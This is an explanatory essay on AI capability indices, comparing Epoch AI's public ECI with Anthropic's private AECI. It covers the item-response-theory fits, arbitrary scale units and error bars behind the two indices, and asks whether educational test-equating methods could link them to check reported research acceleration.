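# Test equating and AI labs' private capability scores

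## What a capability index is and why its units are arbitrary

A capability index gives each AI model a single number for its general ability, estimated from the model's scores on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public index called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a private version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which it fits mostly to internal benchmarks.

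The statistics behind both come from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare candidates who took different tests. Translating scores from one scale to another is called linking. Equating is the strictest kind of linking, in which it makes no difference afterward which test a candidate took. Whether such methods could put a lab's private scores and a public index on one scale depends first on what kind of numbers those scores and that index are.

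### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark becomes less informative as models approach its maximum score. A typical example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of roughly 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects, whose history the newsletter Understanding AI has traced. When MMLU came out in 2020, the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score. The gap of less than four points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 is a poor measure of how much the models improved, because the test had almost no room left for higher scores.

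Researchers call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures it by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap. When the result is small, noise alone could explain the order of the top models. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks examined were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private seemed to help little, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak.

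Hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, is too hard to show the large difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3. In the scores Epoch AI published with an early version of its index, both models get 0% on it, to the nearest percent. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for an American school mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 4% and Mistral Medium 3 scores 32%.

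Three mathematics tests from the same data show how an index gets round this:

- On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Llama 2 7B scores 17%, Llama 2 70B scores 70% and the original GPT-4 scores 92%.
- On the OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4 scores 1% and GPT-5 scores 87%.
- On FrontierMath, GPT-5 scores 25%.

None of these tests alone could place Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 on a common scale. But GPT-4 scores near the top of the first test's range and near the bottom of the second's, and GPT-5 took both the second and the third, so the three ranges can be joined end to end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), on which the ECI is based, calls this stitching. It requires models that have taken several benchmarks, so the paper excludes every model with scores on three or fewer.

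### The exam model

When educational testing methods are applied to AI, the model is the test taker, the benchmark is the test and each question is an item. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items on the same scale. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes versions for educational tests in which the chance of a right answer rises as ability increases relative to difficulty, and a discrimination parameter controls how sharply it rises. Some versions add a parameter for lucky guesses. Researchers have applied IRT to AI for about a decade. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) used it for language systems.

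The comparison with exams is inexact in one respect. An exam board knows which candidate got which question right, but for many AI benchmarks only the average score is available. Ho and colleagues therefore fit their model to averages, treating a whole benchmark as an exam board would treat a single question. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes it count for twice as much in the index, even though the split adds no new information about any model.

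The formula, as Epoch AI uses it, is a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score is higher when C is greater than D and lower when C is less than D. The curve flattens towards 0% and 100%, so the formula can handle tests that are too hard or too easy. The slope sets how quickly the score rises in between. Ho and colleagues relate it to the spread of difficulty within a benchmark. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one needs only a little more capability to do most of them, so the curve is steep.

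Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Capability C | C − D | Expected score on WeirdML (a = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −5.4 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | −0.4 | 49% | 48% |
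| 150 | 4.6 | 59% | 72% |

The ARC-AGI entry for a model at 150 can be checked by hand. The product a(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, exp(−0.966) is about 0.38, and the expected score is 1/1.38, or 72%. (For a model at 140, the rounded slope gives 24%, which doesn't quite match the entry, so Epoch AI presumably used more decimals.) Moving from 140 to 150 raises the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/a points of capability, or about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

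So a jump in a benchmark score has no fixed meaning unless one knows the slope. Nobody knows C, D or a beforehand. All three are estimated from the scores alone, by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce those scores best. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, the Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images. C is therefore best read as whatever the chosen benchmarks have in common.

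### The free zero and the free unit

The scores do not settle the numbers completely. Take any positive number k and any number m, and replace every capability C by kC + m, every difficulty D by kD + m and every slope a by a/k. Then

(a/k) × ((kC + m) − (kD + m)) = (a/k) × k(C − D) = a(C − D).

The m cancels in the subtraction and the k cancels in the multiplication. Every model's expected score on every benchmark stays the same, so no amount of benchmark data could give a reason to prefer one set of numbers over the other. With k = 10 and m = −1,000, the model at 150 moves to 500, the difficulty of ARC-AGI moves from 145.4 to 454, and its slope shrinks to 0.021. The product is 0.021 × 46 = 0.966, which again gives an expected score of 72%. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees but measure the same temperatures.

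Somebody therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. According to the overview *Item Response Theory* (2021), exam statisticians usually set the average ability to 0 and the variance of ability to 1. The scale then depends on who sat the exam. Testing companies convert the scores again before reporting them, because candidates would struggle with small, often negative decimals. The SAT runs from 200 to 800 and the ACT from 1 to 36, and Moses notes that test makers are advised to pick ranges that nobody will mistake for a count of right answers.

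Some models have scores published on both of Epoch AI's scales, so comparing the two sets of scores shows which properties depend on the units.

| Model | Ho and colleagues' scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 136.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 149.6 |

The percentage difference between two models' scores is meaningless because it depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. GPT-5 scores 19% higher than GPT-4 on the ECI and 66% higher on the older scale. Comparisons between gaps are more consistent across scales. For example, o1-mini scores roughly halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both.

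Two models are enough to work out the conversion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 give k = 23.4 and m = 87.7, which puts GPT-4 at 125.1, close to its listed 125.7. The conversion gives o1-mini 138.2, 1.4 points too high. No choice of units can remove every such discrepancy, because Epoch AI fitted the two scales to different collections of scores and the models' estimates shifted slightly relative to each other.

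That is a mild case because one organisation used one method and largely the same public benchmarks. In general, two indices that different people fit separately will differ by an unknown k and m, even if both measure the same ability without error. Subtracting a score on one from a score on the other therefore gives a meaningless number, as it would with Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures.

The scale can also be changed in ways other than stretching and shifting, though specialists dispute whether this matters. If the curve must be logistic, stretching and shifting are the only changes that leave the predictions the same; *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) includes a proof for a model of this family. Some specialists conclude that the points on such a scale are equal steps, as degrees are. Moses records that others reject this inference, and they have a reasonable case, because the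 logistic shape is itself an assumption. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) shows how to re-express ability on a different scale and bend the curves to match, without changing the predicted answers.

Suppose the best model gains ten ECI points every year, from 130 to 140 to 150. Now define a new scale on which every ten ECI points double the score, so the same models score 1, 2 and 4. If the curves relating capability to benchmark scores are adjusted to match, the new scale predicts every benchmark result equally well. Progress is steady on the ECI scale, but the yearly gain doubles on the new one. A forum essay, *General capability*, goes further and argues that the relation between benchmark scores and the abilities people care about could take almost any shape. The problem is smaller when linking two indices that both assume the logistic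 form. The choice of scale still matters whenever someone treats a straight line on a chart of such an index as a natural baseline.

### What rests on the scale

AI companies and their critics draw such lines. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Outsiders who doubt this can refit the index to the public scores and check for the speedup themselves.

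The AECI does not allow that. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report a lab publishes alongside a model), Anthropic computed a slope ratio, the rate of improvement after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI assistance had doubled the pace, based on interviews with its researchers and other evidence besides the index. It also warned that AECI scores are "not directly comparable" to public ECI scores. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 again states that internal measures show no sustained doubling due to AI.

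METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's pace for eleven weeks with access to internal data. Its findings came out in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. These estimates cover acceleration from every cause, so they do not directly contradict Anthropic's narrower claim about AI assistance. But readers cannot reproduce them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

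Safety decisions depend on this. Anthropic's policy treats a large AI-driven acceleration of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Arbitrary units do not by themselves distort a slope ratio, because the factor k multiplies both the earlier and later rates and cancels, while m drops out of both. If the AECI were the ECI in other units, the same models would show the same bend on either index, and the public scores would be enough to check a lab's account of its own pace. If the bends differ, the cause must be the benchmarks, the models included in the fit, or noise. The question is whether test equating can translate between the two scales well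 enough to tell these causes apart, and whether the jumps in Anthropic's private index remain after translation.

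## Epoch's public index and Anthropic's private version of it

The ECI and the AECI use the same logistic formula and share some data. In the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes the AECI as a fork of the ECI, meaning an adapted version of Epoch AI's implementation. The indices differ mainly in which scores go into the fit and what their error bars measure. Different scores could produce a jump on one index but not the other, and the error bars show how large a jump has to be before chance becomes a poor explanation.

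### How Epoch AI estimates the ECI

In mid-2026 the ECI combined scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Its other scores then count too, even those close to 0% or 100%.

The reason for such a rule is that scores near 0% give little information about a model's capability. On the logistic curve, one more point of capability raises the expected score by roughly a × p × (1 − p), where a is the benchmark's slope and p is the model's current expected score. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, that is about 5 percentage points for a model at 50% and 0.2 for a model at 1%.

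Epoch AI fits the index with Bayesian statistics. The analyst begins with a range of values that each unknown might take, called a prior, and uses the data to work out which of those values are plausible. The priors for capability and difficulty are very wide, with every value from −50 to 50 on a provisional scale equally likely. Epoch AI gives the fit no information about a model's release date, its developer or the computing power behind it, so any steady rise in ECI scores over the years comes from the benchmark results and not from an assumption about progress.

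The logistic formula gives only the expected score, and real scores scatter around it, so Epoch AI estimates a noise level σ for each benchmark and assumes that the standard deviation of the scores is 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected score. With σ at 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Missing the expected score by five points is therefore much more surprising at 99%, where it is two and a half standard deviations, than at 50%, where it is half of one. Because each benchmark has its own σ, noisier benchmarks have less influence on the final scores.

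A standard run of the fit draws 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, rather than finding a single best set. Sets that explain the scores well turn up more often. A model's ECI is its average capability over all the draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

Before averaging, Epoch AI stretches and shifts each draw separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This affects the intervals, for example when two draws agree about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a third model but disagree slightly about GPT-5.

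| Draw | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (provisional) | GPT-5 (provisional) | Third model (provisional) | Third model's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 160 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 155 |

In the first draw, the third model is 1.5 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is, which gives 130 + 1.5 × 20 = 160. In the second, it is 1.25 times as far above, which gives 155. The third model's provisional capability is the same in both draws, so the difference in its score comes entirely from uncertainty about GPT-5. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is fixed at 150. The effect is largest for models that score far outside the range from 130 to 150, as the best models now do.

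(When the index began, the GPT-5 at 150 was the version run at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. That is how GPT-5 at high effort could have a listed score of 149.6. More effort should not make a model less capable, so the small difference is probably noise.)

An interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty about a model's capability that remains after one accepts the formula and the 41 benchmarks. It excludes the possibility that 41 other benchmarks would have put the models in a different order.

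### What the 2025 paper did differently

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a simpler method. Google DeepMind paid for the paper, and some of its safety researchers wrote it with Epoch AI staff. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That was about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores, or about seven per model on average. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, run under consistent conditions. Others came from outside sources, which often gave different models different scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools or make several attempts).

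Ho and colleagues fitted the logistic formula by least squares, minimizing the total of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit took a few seconds and gives one set of numbers. Unlike the present ECI, it gives a gap of five percentage points the same weight everywhere on the curve and on every benchmark.

The entry rule was looser too, because a model's four or more scores could all be close to zero.

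Their error bars came from a sensitivity test. They moved one model's capability away from its best estimate until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%, and drew the bar to that point. A long bar means quite different capability values would fit the scores nearly as well. But the 5% threshold is arbitrary and the bars have no probability attached, so they can't be read as 90% or 95% intervals. The switch to a Bayesian fit is an improvement for anyone who wants to know whether two models differ by more than noise.

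Ho and colleagues measured how well one number per model predicts actual scores using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than the average. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They also compared the index with the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models with known time horizons and used the rest to check it. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the typical single benchmark. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but that figure is based on only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get from so few.

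These results support treating C as something real that many benchmarks share. The evidence is weaker at the top of the scale, which is the range that arguments about acceleration concern. Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most of the scores lay on the flat part of the curve.

### How Anthropic builds the AECI

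Anthropic introduced its index in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The fit covered about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted all the data together so that the difficulties of internal and external benchmarks would be on the same scale.

Benchmark scores can be arranged in a grid with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark. Epoch AI's data fill some of the cells for many developers' models on public benchmarks, while Anthropic's results fill some of the cells for Claude models on internal benchmarks. Only a few models and evaluations appear in both sets, and Anthropic calls this connection sparse.

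Without any connection between them, the two areas would be separate scales, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit. A few shared scores are enough in principle to put them on one scale, but the result then depends heavily on those scores. If some of them are off, perhaps because Anthropic and Epoch AI ran the same benchmark with different scaffolds, Anthropic's whole area can shift or stretch relative to the rest. This would barely change the order of the Claude models, but the distance between a Claude model and a GPT model could be badly wrong.

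Anthropic counts different configurations of a model as separate models in the fit, for example the same model with and without written reasoning before its answer. It keeps only each model's configuration with the highest AECI for its trend over time. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do at its best, but the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. This excess grows with the number of configurations, so if recent models come with more effort settings than older ones did, their scores will look slightly better for that reason alone.

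Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. It uses whatever capability benchmarks its teams regularly track, which it calls the "natural" distribution, and it concedes that this is itself a selection. The selection matters for the reason Ho and colleagues gave when they discussed splitting a benchmark in two. A company that tracks thirty coding benchmarks and three on medicine will get an index that is mostly about coding, even if no one intended it. Readers can inspect the 41 benchmarks in the ECI and object to them, but they can't do this with the hundreds in the AECI.

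Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, with fitted difficulties below the model's own level. They therefore give less information about the newest model than one would expect from hundreds of benchmarks.

### What Anthropic's error bars measure

To get its error bars, Anthropic refits the whole statistical model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the scores an AI model receives in those refits. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported an AECI of 161.98, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00, based on 46 benchmarks, of which an average refit would have used about 37.

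Anthropic's error bars show how much a score depends on which benchmarks are included, while the ECI's intervals show how precisely a fixed set of benchmarks determines a score. Because these are different kinds of uncertainty, no standard multiplier converts a 95% interval on one index into a 90% interval on the other.

Anthropic's error bars are also likely to be too narrow, because any two of the refits share most of their benchmarks and so resemble each other more than refits to two fresh collections of benchmarks would. For a plain average of independent results, if each subsample contains a fraction f of the data, the standard deviation of the subsample averages is √((1 − f)/f) times the true standard error. For f = 0.8, that is half the true standard error.

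The factor of two is only approximate because an AECI score is not a plain average. But Anthropic describes no correction for the overlap, and if it made none, the interval for Mythos 5.1 should be about 22 points wide instead of 11. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI is 20 points.

A comparison between two Claude models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Leaving out a benchmark on which both did well lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels in the difference between them. Anthropic could show this by publishing an interval for the difference. In July it gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, and called the two statistically indistinguishable. The gap was only 0.8, so any reasonable method would have given the same result.

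The interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 7 points above the estimate but less than 4 below it, probably because there are too few hard benchmarks. When a model scores 95% on most of the benchmarks left in a refit, a small change in the fitted curves can raise its estimated capability a lot, because the curves are nearly flat at that score.

### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

The table sets out the main differences. The details of the AECI come from Anthropic's cards of April, July and early September 2026.

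| | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the fit | Those with at least four scores between 10% and 90% | About 300, mostly from Epoch AI's data |
| Benchmarks | 41 | Hundreds, mostly internal |
| Models with a fixed score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130; Anthropic names no other |
| Effort settings | Separate entries for some settings, such as GPT-5 (high); no stated rule | A separate model for each configuration; the trend uses the highest |
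| Intervals | 90%, from the Bayesian fit | 95%, from 100 refits on 80% of the benchmarks |
| Published | Scores, benchmark data and code | Charts, plus scores, intervals and benchmark counts for some models |

Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores for two reasons. The first is that too little data connects internal and external results. Anthropic could reduce this shortage by running more public benchmarks on its own models or more internal benchmarks on other companies' models. The second is that internal benchmarks largely determine the index, and more data would not help with that. If the internal benchmarks test somewhat different abilities from the public ones, the two indices measure different things and would disagree even if both were free of error.

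Another problem is that fixing one model's score sets the zero of the scale but not the size of a point. The captions to Anthropic's recent charts mention only Claude 3.5 Sonnet as fixed. Anthropic may also hold GPT-5 at 150, as one would expect in a fork of Epoch AI's implementation. If so, the size of an AECI point depends on the estimated distance between a Claude model and an OpenAI model, and the sparse connection makes that kind of distance the hardest to estimate. An error there would stretch or shrink every gap between Claude models. If Anthropic sets the size of a point in some other way, an AECI point could be any size relative to an ECI point. Both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which makes them look more alike than anyone outside the company can confirm.

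Outsiders can still estimate the two numbers that describe a benchmark in the private index, its difficulty and its slope, for the few benchmarks in Anthropic's April chart by measuring their bars. Each bar runs from the AECI at which a model should score 25% to the AECI at which it should score 75%, with the 50% level marked. The 50% level is the benchmark's difficulty D. The length of the bar gives the slope a, because the distance from 25% to 75% on a logistic curve is 2.2/a. On the ECI, for example, ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so its bar would be about 10.5 points long.

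Anthropic shares more with selected outsiders than with the public. For the test of Mythos 5.1, it gave METR the scores of that model and other Claude models on 212 benchmarks. The public learned the number of benchmarks but not the scores.

### Changes since April

Anthropic described no new method in its summer cards. For Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it referred readers to the April description and again used 100 refits. It updates the dataset and reruns the entire fit for each new card, so older models' scores shift slightly each time. Anthropic says these shifts fall within the error bars.

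That continuity is documented only up to 1 September. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.) *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the November card, devotes a section to the AECI, so the index was still in use by then. Anyone charting scores from these two cards with earlier ones should first check that the method has stayed the same.

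The AECI also covers models that the public cannot use. The chart in METR's November assessment includes some of them under labels such as Model 2 and Model 3 Early. In its summary of a separate test, METR (2026) identifies Model 3 Early as the version of Mythos 5.2 that it examined in September. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commentator dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and Model 3 Early have the same dates on the chart as two public models, and took them to be different checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of those models. The AECI scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. If dprkay is right, one model can have two scores that far apart, and anyone comparing an AECI score with an ECI score must check that both belong to the same version.

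### Private indices at other labs

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other lab publishes a comparable private index. Google DeepMind is the closest to the method because it funded and co-wrote the 2025 paper, but the ECI is an independent product and Epoch AI holds all the rights to it. A lab could build a private version with little effort, since the code is public, Epoch AI's data already cover many developers' models, and every large lab has internal benchmark results to add. It could easily use such an index for its own planning without disclosing it.

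## What equating requires, and the weaker kinds of link

Anyone can calculate a conversion between two sets of scores. In its 1999 report *Uncommon Measures*, the US National Research Council gave the extreme example of a formula linking a reading test to a mathematics test, which could be calculated even though nobody could say what the converted scores meant. A table that converts AECI scores into ECI scores would be just as easy to produce. Its usefulness would depend on how many of the requirements for equating the two indices meet and, if they do not meet them all, on which weaker kind of link they can support.

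### The five requirements

Exam boards mostly equate different versions of one exam, known as forms. The simplest method matches averages and spreads. Suppose form A has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and form B has an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 12. A score of 60 on A is one standard deviation above average, so it converts to 67 on B. A more flexible method matches percentiles, so the 80th-percentile score on A converts to the 80th-percentile score on B.

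Both calculations produce a result even from unsuitable data, so specialists judge that result against a list of requirements. The usual five come from Dorans and Holland's *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000).

The two forms must measure the same construct, meaning the same ability or body of knowledge. Suppose one mathematics form consists of equations and the other of long word problems. A candidate who is good at mathematics but still learning English will do worse on the word problems, and no conversion can correct this without also raising the scores of fluent readers. Moses also lists equal testing conditions as a requirement. Allowing calculators on only one form would violate it.

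The forms must also be equally reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates rather than chance. If the pass mark is 70%, a candidate with an even chance of getting each question right has a 17% chance of passing a 10-question form, but only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of passing a 100-question form. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) recounts the equating lore that weak candidates who don't mind a gamble should choose the less reliable form.

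Symmetry means that converting a score from A to B and back returns the original score. A table that converts 70 on A to 66 on B, but 66 on B to 63 on A, is not symmetric. Such tables are common because they result whenever an analyst predicts one score from another.

In 1980, Frederic Lord proposed the equity requirement, that it should make no difference to candidates at any level of ability which form they take. More precisely, among candidates of the same ability, the converted A scores must have the same distribution as the B scores. Equal averages aren't enough. Suppose form A has 20 questions of medium difficulty, while form B has 10 very easy and 10 very hard ones. A middling candidate has a 50% chance of getting each question on A right, but on B gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. This candidate averages 10 out of 20 on both forms, but if the pass mark is 12,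 has a 25% chance of passing A and no chance of passing B. This can happen even if the forms are equally reliable, because reliability is a single figure for all the candidates together.

Population invariance means that the conversion is the same whichever group of candidates supplies the data. It fails easily when two exams mix subjects in different proportions, for example when mathematics makes up half of exam A and a quarter of exam B, and reading makes up the rest of each.

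| School | Mathematics average | Reading average | Exam A average | Exam B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| South | 40 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

An analyst who matches averages at North will convert 60 on A to 50 on B, while an analyst who does the same at South will convert 60 on A to 70 on B. Neither has made a mistake, but a candidate's converted score depends on which school the analyst used data from.

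### Lord's objection and the reply

Lord also argued that real exams cannot achieve perfect equity. It requires the two forms to be either statistically identical, which makes a conversion unnecessary, or both free of measurement error, which no exam is.

The 20-question forms show why. Suppose a strong candidate has an 80% chance on each question of A, and on B gets every easy question right and has an even chance on each hard one. This candidate averages 16 on A and 15 on B. If the middling candidate scores 14 on A through good luck, and the strong one scores 14 through bad luck, equity requires the middling candidate's 14 to become 10, the only score that candidate ever gets on B. The strong candidate's 14 is a little over one standard deviation below their average, and the equally unlucky score on B is about 13. One table cannot convert 14 to both 10 and 13. Without measurement error,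 candidates of different ability would never get the same score by luck, so the problem would disappear.

Practitioners accept the argument but still equate tests. Moses calls the requirements aspirational and recommends making both forms highly reliable so that luck has little effect on scores. If two forms measure the same construct with equal reliability, and candidates' error-free scores on them are linearly related, matching averages and spreads achieves a limited kind of equity. At each level of ability, the converted scores have the same average and spread as scores on the other form. Candidates are unlikely to notice the remaining differences.

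Wim van der Linden went further and proposed a separate conversion for each level of ability. The middling candidate's 14 would then become 10, and the strong candidate's 14 would become 13. Critics object that two people who gave the same answers on the same form would receive different scores. Moses would use such conversions only to check how far an ordinary conversion departs from equity. That limit seems right for an exam that decides admissions.

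The practitioners' reply works for exams like the SAT, where one organization writes every form from the same blueprint, but it works much less well for tests that different people wrote for different purposes.

### Weaker links

For those tests, Robert Mislevy in 1992 and Robert Linn in 1993 described calibration, projection and moderation as weaker kinds of link. Holland and Dorans revised this scheme in 2006 and included concordance as one of its categories.

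| Kind of link | What the two tests have in common | Example | What a converted score is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | One blueprint, the same conditions, equal reliability | Two forms of the SAT | Any purpose, in place of the original |
| Calibration | One ability, but different length, difficulty or reliability | A short screening test and the full test | Comparisons that allow for each test's own margin of error |
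| Concordance | Similar content, uses and reliability | The SAT and the ACT | Comparisons within the kind of group that supplied the data |
| Projection | A group of people who took both | Predicting SAT scores from the PSAT, an earlier test in the same series | A best guess at one score from the other |
| Moderation | Only a general subject | Judges matching grades from two school systems | Very general comparisons |

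Moses avoids the term "calibration" because some specialists use it for scales that span several school grades and others use it for fitting an IRT model. The ECI's method of combining benchmarks is a kind of calibration in the older sense, since one formula places benchmarks of very different difficulty on one scale. According to the National Research Council, IRT calibration works only when all the items assess the same material, a condition that suits exam questions better than AI benchmarks.

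Projection differs from the other links because it is a prediction. Take two exams that both have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The best straight-line prediction is

predicted B = 50 + 0.8 × (A − 50).

A candidate with 70 on A therefore has a predicted score of 66 on B. To predict A from B, the analyst swaps A and B in the formula. A candidate with 66 on B then has a predicted score of 62.8 on A. These are the scores from the example above, which violated the symmetry rule.

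Both predictions are correct. Candidates who score 70 on A are more likely to have had a good day than a bad one, and more likely to have strengths that happen to suit A, so on average they will do less well on B. High scorers on B will likewise do less well, on average, when they take A. Paul Holland points out that statisticians have known since Francis Galton's work in 1888 that the two prediction lines are not inverses of each other. Projected scores are also less spread out than actual scores. In this example their standard deviation is 8, not 10, so a table of projections understates how far the best candidates are above the average.

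A concordance is symmetric and keeps the full spread of scores because it matches percentiles or standard deviations, but it predicts less well than projection. An analyst could match the distributions of two columns of random numbers perfectly, and a number in one column would still not help predict the number beside it. For this reason Dorans proposed a minimum correlation of 0.866 for publishing a concordance. At that level, prediction from one test removes half of the uncertainty about the other, since 1 − √(1 − 0.866²) = 0.5. Moses calculated that the concordance itself needs a slightly higher correlation, 0.875, to remove half. Below these levels Dorans recommends projection.

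### The SAT and the ACT

American colleges accept either the SAT or the ACT for admission, and the standard way to compare applicants who took different exams is a concordance. To build one, analysts collect the scores of students who took both exams, exclude those who waited too long between them, and match scores at the same percentile. Students who take both are not typical, so for the 2018 concordance the exams' owners also weighted the data to resemble each exam's full population of test takers.

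The result is useful, but it is not equating, because the exams have different blueprints and the conversion depends on who supplied the data. In earlier concordances, mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total. Moses reports that the conversion differed between women and men and between racial groups, largely because of this difference in weights. A student who was much better at mathematics than at reading had good reason to prefer the SAT, whatever scores the table listed as equivalent. An admissions office can still use the table as a rough guide, but it would be a mistake to reject one applicant in favor of another because of a ten-point difference between a real SAT score and a converted one.

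### Linking state tests to a national scale

American states write their own school tests, and schools also buy commercial ones. President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in 1997. Some opponents suggested linking the existing tests instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether that was feasible. The obvious common scale was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in every state.

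*Uncommon Measures*, the council's answer, concluded that no single scale could compare the full range of state and commercial tests, and that it was not feasible to report individual students' results from all those tests on the NAEP scale. Linking fewer tests would not help much unless they were very similar. The committee pointed to differences in content, format, margin of error, use and stakes, and the council's review of earlier links shows how such differences weakened those links.

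In North Carolina, researchers linked scores on the state mathematics test to NAEP by giving 2,824 students questions from both. The link predicted the state's overall results with modest error. But it needed separate corrections of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, so it was unsuitable for converting an individual student's score.

In North Carolina and Kentucky, scores rose somewhat more over time on the state tests than on NAEP. The council attributes this to teachers shifting toward the content of the state test, which had consequences for schools, while nobody taught toward NAEP. The state test in effect became easier for each new group of students, so a link from its early years went out of date.

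The Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s had gone better. Researchers linked eight commercial reading tests using 21 groups of about 5,000 students each, and the converted scores were reasonably comparable. The conversions were similar for boys and girls but differed between racial groups. By the time the study came out, publishers had changed the tests, so the results were obsolete.

California later considered letting each school district choose its test from an approved list. The plan would have linked the tests to one another and given financial rewards to high-scoring schools. Critics feared that districts would pick whichever test best fitted their curriculum. The state dropped the plan and chose one test for everyone.

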